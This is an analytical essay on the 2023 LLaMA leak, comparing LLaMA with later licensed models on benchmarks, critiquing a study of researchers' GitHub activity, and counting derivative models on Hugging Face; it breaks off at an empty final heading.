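The two OpenAssistant models both learned from the same project's volunteer conversations. The LLaMA version scored 6.41 and the Pythia version 4.32. Some of that gap is due to size and data, because the LLaMA version's base model is almost three times as large and the two models appear from their file names to come from different rounds of fine-tuning.

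Vicuna-7B and MPT-7B-Chat are a fairer comparison, because they are the same size and both were trained partly on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Vicuna scored 0.58 points higher on MT-bench, and its Arena rating implies that it would win 57% of matchups against MPT. On MMLU, it scored 15 points higher. An ordinary user would therefore have noticed a modest difference, while someone who needed correct facts would have noticed a much larger one.

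One score is not enough to compare these models. Falcon-40B-Instruct did worse than Vicuna-7B as a chatbot but better on MMLU, so it probably combined a stronger base model with weaker fine-tuning for conversation.

LMSYS noted a "considerable performance gap between LLaMA-based models and those with permissive licenses", and named MPT-7B, Falcon-40B and the fine-tuned OpenLLaMA as examples of permissively licensed models. It left out MPT-30B-chat, which had just tied with Vicuna-13B but was more than twice its size and not licensed for commercial use.

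### Which authorised models reached LLaMA's level

Pythia was available before the leak. EleutherAI, the non-profit group that made it, renamed the models in January 2023, according to its model description, *Pythia-12B*. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras (2023) released Cerebras-GPT, with up to 13 billion weights and a licence that allowed commercial use. Cerebras aimed for the best accuracy per unit of computing, which meant training on only 20 tokens per weight, compared with 77 for LLaMA 13B. Cerebras-GPT therefore took little computing to train for its quality, but it wasn't a serious rival to LLaMA.

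Three models closer to LLaMA in approach, or at least in scale of training, followed in the spring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates the chat version of StableLM to 19 April and RedPajama-INCITE-7B, from the company Together, to 4 May. By early May, researchers at Berkeley had trained OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, on only 300 billion tokens. Even in late June, the 13B OpenLLaMA derivative in LMSYS's table was well behind Vicuna-13B.

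MPT-7B was the first release with a plausible claim to match LLaMA. MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, released it on 5 May 2023 and permitted commercial use. In *Introducing MPT-7B* (2023), the company reported training the model on 1 trillion tokens in 9.5 days for about $200,000. It also tested MPT-7B and LLaMA 7B on the same 12 tasks, and each did better on six.

Larger models came within weeks. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B on 25 May. Its announcement, *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023), said the model ranked above even LLaMA 65B on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The institute dropped its demand for royalties on 31 May, according to AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023). MosaicML released MPT-30B on 22 June. Databricks' *MPT-30B* reports that LLaMA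 33B and Falcon-40B were slightly better with text, while MPT-30B was much better at programming.

Developers choose their own tests, so a common measure makes their models easier to compare. The middle columns below are from *Llama 2*, for which Meta tested its rivals' base models alongside its own. Meta had an interest in the result, but it used a rival's published score whenever that was better than the one Meta measured. The last column shows Epoch AI's scores, each of which combines many tests, from its pages *MPT-30B*, *Llama 2-7B*, *LLaMA-33B* and *Llama 2-70B*.

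| Base model | Public release (2023) | Code | Maths | World knowledge | MMLU | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 5 May | 20.5 | 4.9 | 41.0 | 26.8 | 74 |
| LLaMA 7B | Leaked | 14.1 | 7.0 | 46.2 | 35.1 | 78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18 July | 16.8 | 14.6 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 84 |
| LLaMA 13B | Leaked | 18.9 | 10.9 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 86 |
| MPT-30B | 22 June | 28.9 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 86 |
| Falcon-40B | 25 May | 15.2 | 12.6 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 91 |
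| LLaMA 33B | Leaked | 26.0 | 21.4 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 97 |
| LLaMA 65B | Leaked | 30.7 | 30.8 | 60.5 | 63.4 | 102 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 July | 37.5 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 106 |

MPT-7B looks weaker here than in its maker's tests. It was better than LLaMA 7B at code but barely beat guessing on MMLU. Falcon-40B came behind both LLaMA 65B and LLaMA 33B in all eight groups of skills that Meta tested. Epoch's scores put the models in the same order, so the claim that Falcon-40B had overtaken LLaMA 65B doesn't hold up. Falcon-40B did beat LLaMA 13B at everything except code, and MPT-30B was roughly level with LLaMA 13B.

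The amount of computing largely explains this order. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a model is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

MosaicML estimated that training took 1.89 × 10²³ operations for MPT-30B, 2.40 × 10²³ for Falcon-40B and 2.73 × 10²³ for LLaMA 33B. By the same method, LLaMA 65B took about 5.5 × 10²³, more than twice as many as Falcon-40B, while MPT-7B and LLaMA 7B took about 0.4 × 10²³ each. MosaicML could match the computing used for the smallest LLaMA model for $200,000, so that model soon had a rival, but the 65B model had none until Meta replaced it.

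### The head start for each use

The 137 days to Llama 2 are right for some uses and wrong for others.

| What the developer needed | First authorised substitute | Released (2023) | Days after 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model as good as LLaMA 7B, by MosaicML's tests | MPT-7B | 5 May | 63 |
| The same, by Meta's tests and Epoch's score | Llama 2 7B | 18 July | 137 |
| A base model as good as LLaMA 13B for text, with plenty of memory | Falcon-40B | 25 May | 83 |
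| The same, no larger than LLaMA 13B | Llama 2 13B | 18 July | 137 |
| A base model as good as LLaMA 33B, of similar size | None by 18 July | – | More than 137 |
| A base model as good as LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | 18 July | 137 |
| A chatbot as good as Vicuna-13B on MT-bench | MPT-30B-chat | 22 June | 111 |
| A chatbot as good as Vicuna-33B on MT-bench | None by 2 August | – | More than 152 |
| A lawful commercial product | The leak gave no licence for one | – | 0 |

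Authorised small base models probably took more than 63 days but fewer than 137 to catch up with LLaMA. MPT-7B could reasonably replace LLaMA for a hobbyist learning to fine-tune, or in a program that continues or rewrites text, but it was a poor substitute when the task was answering factual questions.

The 33B model had the longest head start of any base model, because Meta trained a 34B version of Llama 2 but didn't release it. Meta explained in the *Llama 2* paper that it had lacked time to test the model's safety sufficiently. Llama 2 13B came close to LLaMA 33B but scored lower on seven of the eight groups of tests. LLaMA 33B was also about the largest model that a single gaming card could hold at 4 bits, so only people with more memory could move up to Llama 2 70B.

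Llama 2 didn't immediately produce the best open chatbot either. In a 2 August copy of LMSYS's table on Hugging Face, Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat has an MT-bench score of 6.86, below Vicuna-33B's 7.12. Vicuna-33B had only come out in June, so its users were a few weeks ahead of Llama 2 rather than five months. At 13B, Llama 2 caught up at once. When LMSYS rebuilt Vicuna-13B on it, the score rose from 6.39 to 6.57.

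In June, the highest-scoring chatbots in LMSYS's table that companies could lawfully sell as part of a product were MPT-30B-Instruct (5.22) and Falcon-40B-Instruct (5.17). A month later, companies could also build products on Llama-2-70b-chat.

### Whether the substitutes depended on the leak

The evidence suggests that MosaicML and the others did not need the leaked files to make their models. If they had, the figures above would understate the leak's effect. MosaicML trained MPT-7B from scratch on its own selection of text. Part of that text came from RedPajama, Together's attempt to replicate LLaMA's training data. Together needed the list of sources in the LLaMA paper, which Weights & Biases' *Meta AI Released LLaMA* had summarised by 25 February, six days before the torrent.

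The OpenLLaMA team could likewise work from Meta's paper, and the weights are useful mainly for checking the result. MosaicML ran LLaMA 7B through its own tests, so it had a copy, but a company could get one through Meta's form. If Meta had refused, MosaicML could still have compared its model with the scores in the paper.

MosaicML released MPT-7B seventy days after Meta announced LLaMA, which is enough time for a well-equipped company to read the paper, collect the training text and train a 7B model. MosaicML wrote that it had built its models in only a few weeks, using software it had been developing for two years. The leak may still have influenced companies' decisions by showing how much demand there was for such models, but that would not mean they needed the leaked files to build their own.

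Llama 2 depended on the leak even less, at least at the start. According to the model card at the end of its paper, Meta trained it between January and July 2023, so training began at least a month before the leak and more than three weeks before Meta announced the original LLaMA. The text used in the first stage of training ends in September 2022.

The dates on the model card show that Meta didn't begin Llama 2 in response to the leak, although it would have had time to. Training the whole family took 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about 67 days on 2,048 chips, the number Meta used for LLaMA, and that would have fitted between March and July. The card doesn't show when Meta decided to release the weights publicly, or whether the leak influenced the release date and the licence. Some of the fine-tuning data was as recent as July, so Meta was working on the chat versions almost until the release.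 It could presumably have published the base models sooner.

### Whether the derivatives only sounded better

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) argues that models like Vicuna and Alpaca had learned to write like ChatGPT without gaining much of its ability. If this is right, the many chatbots that followed the leak were less of an advance than they seemed.

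Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA 7B and 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had shared. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Objective tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before the fine-tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10. Scores on MMLU and a programming test did not improve. But the style had become almost identical to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.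 In one example, the fine-tuned model explained a machine-learning method as confidently and clearly organised as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13B model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27. Using a larger base model also consistently improved results. They conclude that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models.

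Wang and colleagues agree about base models but think imitation can teach more than style if the data is varied enough. Their results give this some support. Training LLaMA 13B on shared ChatGPT conversations raised its score on school maths, which Gudibande and colleagues hadn't tested, from 14.5 to 27.0. It also raised MMLU from 42.3 to 49.3, though most of that gain is probably due to format. Wang and colleagues asked the questions without worked examples, which puts a raw base model at a disadvantage. When Meta gave the same base model five examples first, it scored 46.9, only 2.4 points below the trained model.

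Fine-tuning also added less to larger models. On the five tests other than AlpacaEval, training on Wang and colleagues' full mix of data raised LLaMA 7B's average by 9.5 points and LLaMA 65B's by only 1.6. Someone who downloaded the leaked 65B files therefore had most of the model's measurable ability before doing any fine-tuning.

The objection therefore weakens the estimate of 111 days for a chatbot like Vicuna-13B, which rests on scores that reward style. A developer could have taught much of that style to a base model that was already public. The objection strengthens the base-model figures, which don't have this problem and matter more if fine-tuning can't make up for a weak base. If so, nobody could have made Pythia equal to LLaMA by training it on better conversations, and developers without LLaMA would have had to wait for MPT-7B, Falcon-40B or Llama 2. The chatbot estimate should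 still be discounted only moderately, since raters also preferred the imitations built on larger base models.

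## A study of researchers' activity on GitHub after LLaMA

LLaMA was clearly better than the base models already public. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) tests whether it led developers to do more work or only to switch models. Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, was studying why companies give advanced models away. One possible reason is that outsiders then do research the company can use. The paper counts language-model researchers' activity on GitHub in the weeks around 24 February 2023, the day Meta announced LLaMA.

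### How the comparison works

Habibi identified about 6,400 language-model researchers, defined as GitHub users who had contributed to the code for a paper on language models. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the game engine Godot and the home-automation program Home Assistant. Habibi excluded Meta employees and any researchers who had made no contributions in the weeks before the release. Most contributions are commits (saved changes to code), but GitHub also counts code reviews, reports of problems and proposed changes.

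The method is *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the researchers averaged 10 contributions a week before an event and 16 after it, while the other programmers went from 8 to 9. The estimated effect is the researchers' increase minus the other programmers' increase, or 6 − 1 = 5. The two groups don't have to be equally active, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the event. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that affects only the researchers in the same weeks.

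Habibi didn't use the raw number of contributions as the main outcome. For each user and week, the outcome is

(*c* − *c̄*) / *c̄*

where *c* is the user's contributions that week and *c̄* is their weekly average before the event. Someone who used to average 4 and now makes 10 scores (10 − 4) / 4 = 1.5, or 150% above their own baseline. Habibi then fitted the equation

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *β*ₜ*T*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

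Here *y*ᵢₜ is the outcome for user *i* in week *t*, *α*ᵢ is that user's usual level, and *τ*ₜ captures whatever affected everyone that week. *T*ᵢ is 1 for researchers and 0 for the others, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the part the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient of interest, *β*ₜ, is the researchers' extra activity in week *t*. Economists call a week-by-week series of these estimates an *event study*. Using one *β* for all the weeks after the event gives the average effect.

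### What Habibi found

In the first week after the announcement, the researchers' activity fell sharply relative to the comparison group. Habibi thinks they were probably exploring the new model instead of working on their existing projects. Their activity then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. The averages exclude that first week and cover the study's other 20 weeks.

| Researchers' extra activity after the release | All | Academic | Industry |
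|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly contributions | 120% | 135% | 89% |
| The same, with a separate straight-line trend for each group | 134% | 145% | 113%† |
| Weekly contributions, synthetic version | 111% | 125% | 77%† |
| Weekly commits to public projects | 37% | 43% | 27%† |
| Daily contributions, 3–13 March only | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| The same, with separate trends | 62% | 59% | 75% |

† Not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level.

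The synthetic version weights some comparison users and earlier weeks more heavily than others, so that the comparison group's trend before the event runs parallel to the researchers'. The result hardly changes. The 95% confidence interval around the main estimate runs from about 82% to 159%, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise as a whole.

The estimate for 3–13 March is meant to exclude any effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. Habibi used daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's announcement to the day before GPT-4's release, again omitting the first week after the announcement, which left 11 days of data after the event. The estimated rise, 34%, is much smaller than the main estimate, and Habibi suggests that LLaMA's effect had not yet fully developed. Habibi summarizes all the estimates as a rise of 40 to 140%, although this one is slightly below that range.

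### How much more work the researchers did

The outcome behind the 120% rise measures each person against their own baseline and counts everyone equally, so an occasional contributor who goes from one commit a month to four affects it far more than a full-time programmer who goes from 100 to 110. The researchers' total output almost certainly did not rise by that much.

Habibi also ran the analysis on raw counts and found that each researcher made on average 0.78 more contributions a week than the comparison group's change would predict. A Poisson regression, a method suited to counts, gave 1.133. This is much more plausibly a ratio than an ordinary Poisson coefficient. As a ratio, it means about 13% more contributions, and together with the 0.78 it implies that researchers had been making about six a week. As a coefficient, it would mean that activity had tripled from an earlier average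 of less than one contribution every two weeks.

Habibi preferred percentages because raw counts are harder to interpret and give highly active users more influence. That is a fair reason, but the average percentage change can also rise when nothing has changed. Suppose two programmers each make about 10 contributions in a typical eight weeks. In the eight weeks before the event, one happens to make 2 and the other 18. Afterwards both make 10. The first has risen 400% and the second has fallen 44%, an average rise of 178%, even though they made 20 contributions between them in both periods.

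The comparison group has the same problem, so subtracting its change removes the distortion if both groups work equally unevenly. But researchers' activity may well be more uneven, since they work towards papers while many of the others maintain software in daily use. The raw counts rose too, so the evidence for some rise is fairly good, but 13% is probably a better guide than 120% to how much more work the researchers did in total.

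### Trends, GPT-4 and conference deadlines

Habibi acknowledges that language-model research was very active around the time of the release and that there was no direct data on who used LLaMA. The stated aim was to show that releasing a model *can* stimulate research, not to measure by how much. Habibi still thinks the results may be causal because they held up under several checks.

The researchers' activity and the comparison group's were already diverging somewhat before the release. If the researchers' activity was growing faster anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that extra growth to LLaMA. Allowing each group its own straight-line trend raises the main estimate from 120% to 134%, so a steady divergence doesn't explain it. But the same adjustment nearly doubles the estimate for 3–13 March, from 34% to 62%, which suggests that the short-window estimate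 depends a good deal on how one models the weeks before the release.

Conference deadlines may be part of the reason. Two major conferences, ACL and ICML, had deadlines in late January. Habibi sets them aside because they came before LLaMA, but the weeks before LLaMA are the baseline. The daily data start on 25 January, about when the rush to meet the deadlines was ending, so they miss most of the rush but would include any lull that followed. A lull in February would lower the baseline and make March look busier than it was.

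Another conference, NeurIPS, had its deadline on 17 May, in the eleventh week after the release week. Habibi points out that activity was just as high in the twelfth week, so the deadline probably made little difference. This is only moderately reassuring, since researchers start writing code for a conference weeks ahead and often tidy it up afterwards. But the deadline seems unlikely to have caused a rise that had levelled off by early April.

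GPT-4 is harder to rule out. The daily figures show no jump after 14 March, and Habibi concludes that GPT-4 is unlikely to account for the main findings. But LLaMA didn't produce a sudden jump either. Habibi says its effect took weeks to build up, and the same could be true of GPT-4. The average was 34% for 3–13 March and 120% for the whole period, which suggests that most of the rise came after GPT-4 was released.

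Habibi doesn't consider the developer interface OpenAI opened on 1 March, which let programmers build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software at a tenth of the price of OpenAI's previous best text model. Habibi left out the week of the launch, so everything people built with the interface falls in the weeks Habibi measured, including 3–13 March. A cheap new model to test, compare and collect training data from would have made far more difference to language-model researchers than to people working on a game engine, so comparing the two groups can't remove its effect.

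Another problem is that Habibi drew the researchers from papers published up to January 2024, so some are in the group because of code they wrote *after* LLaMA came out. Someone who did little in January 2023 and began a language-model paper in April counts as a researcher whose activity rose, while someone who planned such a paper and dropped it is left out. The group would therefore show some increase even if Meta had never released LLaMA. Habibi tried two other ways of selecting the relevant papers, which gave estimates of 140% and 124%, but both start from the same stock of papers and so have the same weakness.

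Selecting people or dates by output can create large effects out of nothing. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examined a study that dated each scientist's first use of a language model to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their papers. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* papers is

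1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2, the chance of at least one flag is 20% in a month with one paper and 49% in a month with three. The supposed starting date therefore tends to fall in a productive month, and the earlier months, which had no flags, tend to be unproductive. When Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, output still seemed to rise by about 35% after the first flag, compared with 43% using a real detector.

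Habibi used the same date for everyone, so this exact error can't occur. The size of the related error depends on how many of the 6,400 researchers qualified only through later papers.

### Why the study can't separate the release from the leak

Habibi does not mention the leak in the paper or in the LLaMA chapter of *Essays in Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a doctoral thesis with the same estimates. The event studied in both is Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers, which Habibi calls "open-sourcing".

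The omitted week runs from 24 February to 2 March, so the measured period starts on 3 March, the day the torrent appeared. Every week that Habibi counts as "after the release" is therefore also after the leak. The 120% could be attributed to either event, and this calculation can't be used to separate the effect of the release from that of the leak.

The omitted week is too short to show what the restricted release would have done without the leak. Activity fell in that week, the only one when LLaMA was restricted, and rose once anyone could download it, which fits the leak being responsible. But the release alone would probably have produced the same pattern, because researchers needed time to get the files and try out the model before they had any code to share.

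Comparing academics with industry researchers also does little to show whether the leak drove the rise. Some industry researchers had failed to get approval, so one might expect a rise driven by the leak to be larger in industry. It was slightly larger there in the 3–13 March estimates, 40% against 31%, but the margins of error are far wider than that gap. Over the whole period it was larger among academics. Companies also had more reason to respect the licence, which would hide an effect of the leak on their staff.

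The larger problem is that Habibi studied people who publish papers on language models. Meta had such applicants in mind, so they had the best chance of getting LLaMA legitimately and the least to gain from a torrent. The leak mattered most to people with no publications and no institution, and few of them contribute to the code behind research papers. The many volunteers who worked on llama.cpp would not qualify for the study through that work, because llama.cpp isn't the code for a paper. Habibi's baseline rule also excludes researchers who had been inactive on GitHub and returned because of LLaMA.

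Some hobbyists may even be in the comparison group. If a web programmer downloaded the torrent in March and spent the evenings improving llama.cpp, that work would raise the comparison group's activity, and the method would subtract it from the estimate. Habibi recognises that LLaMA may have made the comparison group more active and that the estimates would then be too low. This is a serious flaw when measuring the effect of the leak, because such work is part of that effect.

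The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA gives an idea of how many people the study left out. *Open AI in the Wild* analyses its posts from 10 March 2023, a week after the torrent, to January 2025, and counts 61,408 different commenters. Most of them must have arrived long after the leak, and many ran models without writing code for them. Still, this is nearly ten times the number of researchers Habibi followed.

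### A comparison that could isolate the leak

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of access to ChatGPT by comparing developers in Italy, where it was unavailable for four weeks in the spring of 2023, with developers in France and Portugal, where it remained available. The study covers 88,022 GitHub users over four months. While ChatGPT was unavailable, code output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. GPT-4 and the rest of that spring's news reached all three countries, so their effects largely cancel out in the comparison.

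Even with this design, the results depend on the details. An earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, looked only at the four days before and after it began and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. The 6.4% is also an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT, so it isn't directly comparable with Habibi's estimates. Still, it suggests that a general 120% rise from access to one model would be extraordinary.

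A study can compare programming languages instead of countries. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) uses the fact that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, supported Python from its launch in October 2021 but not R, another language for working with data. This approach is less suited to LLaMA. Projects built on LLaMA could be compared with projects built on older models such as GPT-J or Pythia, but many developers moved from those models to LLaMA. Their move would shrink the comparison group and make LLaMA's effect look too large.

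The torrent reached every country and every programming language at once, so a researcher would have to compare applicants Meta had approved by 2 March with those still waiting for an answer on that date. If the approved applicants went from 10 contributions a week to 13 after 3 March, and the waiting applicants went from 10 to 15, the waiting group's increase would be larger by 2. Both groups had access to GPT-4 and OpenAI's new interface, so that difference would be an estimate of what the leak added for the applicants who were still waiting.

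That estimate would probably be too low. The approved applicants had received the model only a few days earlier, so part of their increase of 3 would be a delayed effect of the release, and the calculation would subtract it from the leak's effect. They also benefited from the leak indirectly, through software that people with unapproved copies helped to improve. Meta didn't approve people at random, either, and if it favoured those with more publications, the two groups might have behaved differently in March anyway. The researcher would therefore need to match applicants with similar records.

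The later approvals allow a simpler test. Suppose someone applied in February and received Meta's email in April. If their first code for LLaMA dates from after the email, they had probably waited for it, and without it they might have waited until Llama 2. If the code dates from mid-March, they had almost certainly used someone else's copy, and the leak saved them the time between that date and the email. With enough such cases, one could estimate what share of applicants used the leaked files and how much earlier they started as a result. The test needs code specific to LLaMA, because total GitHub activity, which Habibi used, includes everything else these people were doing.

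No published study seems to have made either comparison. Later work mostly counts how much people use open models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and compared them with more than 130 that used closed models. CSET's work shows what researchers do with weights, but not whether a leak gave them the weights sooner. *Position* reports that more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies used LLaMA derivatives, but has no comparison group. Running the comparison properly would require the names of Meta's applicants and the dates of its decisions, which Meta has not made public.

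## Counts of derivative models on Hugging Face

Many of the hobbyists missing from Habibi's study posted their models on Hugging Face, where anyone can count them. A model's page rarely shows whether its author had Meta's approval to use LLaMA, so the counts measure how much people built on LLaMA but not how much of that work resulted from the leak.

### LLaMA's descendants on the day of Llama 2

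*On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023) collected the names of the 15,821 models that Hugging Face listed under text generation around noon on 18 July 2023. Meta released Llama 2 that same day, so hardly any of the models can be derived from it.

Gao and Gao grouped the models by name alone. A program cut each name into pieces of two to eight characters, gave rare pieces more weight than common ones, and scored how similar each pair of names was. It linked pairs that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then searched for clusters with many links. This works well for Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, but badly for Koala-13B and WizardLM-13B, which both come from LLaMA and whose names share little except the size. Gao and Gao acknowledge that the method can miss models with arbitrary names.

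They give no total for each family, but they do list the most common words in the names.

| Word | Occurrences | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | 1,597 | OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019 |
| 13b | 770 | A model with 13 billion weights |
| llama | 475 | LLaMA or OpenLLaMA |
| gptq | 393 | A quantized copy for graphics cards |
| pythia | 381 | Pythia |
| opt | 252 | OPT |
| vicuna | 238 | Vicuna |
| bloom | 215 | BLOOM |
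| alpaca | 190 | Alpaca, or another model trained on its data |
| falcon | 168 | Falcon |
| mpt | 118 | MPT |
| delta | 52 | A weight difference |

The counts for "llama", "vicuna" and "alpaca" add up to 903, but a name can contain more than one of these words. If every Vicuna and Alpaca model also had "llama" in its name, the three words would cover only 475 models. At least one of the three therefore appears in between 3% and 6% of the names.

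That range probably understates the number of LLaMA derivatives. "13b" appears 770 times, far more than the other main models of that size (OPT, Cerebras-GPT and OpenLLaMA) can explain. Another 165 names contain "33b" or "65b", sizes that few developers other than Meta used. Including the 7B models, LLaMA probably had more than 1,000 derivatives on the site, or at least 6% of the total. That is a lot for a model less than five months old, although the much older and weaker GPT-2 still had more.

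The word list also suggests that many people had stopped publishing only the difference between their weights and LLaMA's. There were 393 GPTQ files, each containing a complete model at low precision, compared with 52 weight differences. Some of the GPTQ files were made from Falcon or MPT, but anyone who posted one made from Vicuna was in effect redistributing Meta's weights.

Hugging Face was already growing fast before the leak. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports 74,970 models of all kinds on 1 October 2022 and 145,306 on 4 March 2023, the day after the torrent appeared. The total was doubling about every 22 weeks, and at that rate the site would have gained roughly 120,000 more models by 18 July without the leak. One or two thousand LLaMA derivatives are about 1% of that increase, far too few to be noticeable in the site's total.

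### Whether Llama 2 replaced LLaMA

On 27 September 2023, ten weeks after Llama 2 came out, Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* reported more than 30 million downloads of "Llama-based models" through Hugging Face, over 10 million of them in the previous 30 days. Meta didn't separate first-generation downloads from Llama 2 downloads.

The two figures allow a rough split between downloads before and after Llama 2's release on 18 July. About 20 million came before 28 August, so at most that many came before the release. If daily downloads in the six weeks after the release were no higher than in September, those weeks account for at most 14 million, which leaves at least 6 million from before it. Some of the later downloads must also have been of Vicuna and other first-generation models.

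Meta also counted more than 7,000 derivatives. Gao and Gao's survey points to more than 1,000 in July, but it leaves out models that Hugging Face didn't list under text generation, so the real July figure was higher. If new derivatives had appeared at the same average rate before and after Llama 2's release, about 4,600 would already have existed on 18 July, which seems unlikely. The rate therefore probably rose after the release, though it might have risen anyway on a site that was growing so quickly.

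*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) sorts 1,018 language models by type, using their tags as of February 2025. Among those built on a known generation of Llama, it lists 69 as first-generation, 223 as Llama 2 and 62 as Llama 3, so Llama 2 leads the first generation by about three to one. Another 217 are of the Llama type with no generation given, and some of those may be models that other companies trained from scratch on the same design.

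Monthly figures would show how quickly people switched from LLaMA to Llama 2, but no published series seems to separate the two in the summer of 2023. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) counts each base model's fine-tuned models month by month from its release, which for Llama 2 was 18 July 2023. It misses some because it identifies them by their tags and names, which are inconsistent.

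*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives monthly shares of new derivatives, starting in November 2023. That month, Meta's two generations of Llama models together accounted for 25% of new derivatives. Mistral had released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September, and by January 2024 European models, mostly Mistral's, accounted for 58%. So Llama 2 probably replaced LLaMA for most purposes while the total kept growing, and within six months Mistral had overtaken both.

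Even a clear fall in new LLaMA derivatives after July would not prove that Llama 2 was the cause. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models and found that the ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks, less than a third of the 137 days between the leak and Llama 2. Many projects built on LLaMA would have ended by then even without a successor.

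### Amateur developers before LLaMA

Individuals became much more important on Hugging Face in 2023, but LLaMA was probably not the main reason. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They trace the change to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released publicly in August 2022, half a year before LLaMA.

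A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* breaks down the downloads of the most popular models:

| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Image generation | 0.3% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Text generation | 21.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 20.3% |

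In 2023, the share of downloads going to models from individuals doubled, while the share going to text generators halved. Downloads of text generators may still have risen, because total downloads were growing. But thousands of hobbyists were already making LoRA adapters and fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, with its developers' permission. Some of them, or people like them, would presumably have turned to language models once a good one was lawfully available.

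### Missing parents and duplicate copies

To build a family tree, researchers need to know each derivative's parent model. Hugging Face has a tag for this, but uploaders often omit it or fill it in badly. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined the pages of more than 800,000 models. About 60% had no description or no useful information about the model's origin. Many of the others named only the original base model, not the models in between. By the paper's estimate, about 165,000 models, or one in five, named their actual parent.

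The problem is worse for LLaMA than for Llama 2. Meta had not put LLaMA on Hugging Face, so a derivative could name only an unofficial copy as its parent. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a download to the base model by following the recorded parents back as far as they go. If a parent's page is missing, the credit goes to the last uploader reached. A download of a Vicuna derivative whose recorded parent has disappeared is therefore credited to whoever posted the derivative rather than to Meta.

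The download history that Longpre and colleagues used also excludes models removed or made private before they collected the data. Hugging Face had deleted copies of LLaMA at Meta's request from March 2023 onwards, so the record is missing some uploads that came most directly from the leak.

Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. Suppose a developer fine-tunes LLaMA 7B and 13B on the same conversations, then repeats both runs with corrected data, producing four models. Another user posts each model in three formats: 16-bit, GPTQ for graphics cards and GGML for llama.cpp. This creates 12 entries. The same user then combines each model with SuperHOT, an add-on that lets LLaMA models handle longer texts, and posts the results in the same three formats, bringing the total to 24. If a second user posts the same 24 versions, four training runs on one dataset have produced 48 entries.

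"Superhot" appears 143 times in Gao and Gao's word list. Laufer and colleagues found 146 descendants of a single IBM model, and 13 of its 18 direct descendants were quantized copies. Lambert and Brand leave out copies that users have only converted to run on their own computers, so their shares are a better guide to new work than a raw count.

These counts exclude anyone who got LLaMA by torrent or with Presser's script, fine-tuned it at home and kept the result private. There is no good way to estimate how many people did that. Most would have had little reason to post their models, and the licence discouraged it.

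Download figures depend even more on the method of counting, because programs often fetch the same file repeatedly. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small model that helps software compare sentences. Longpre and colleagues, who count each user at most once a day for each model, found only 2.2 billion for the whole site in five years. Llama download figures also conflict. Meta wrote in 2024, about 18 months after the first LLaMA, that downloads were approaching 350 million. Lambert and Brand, who count from November 2023 and filter out abnormal spikes in the early data, found only 324 million by September 2025.

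### Qwen's lead in 2026

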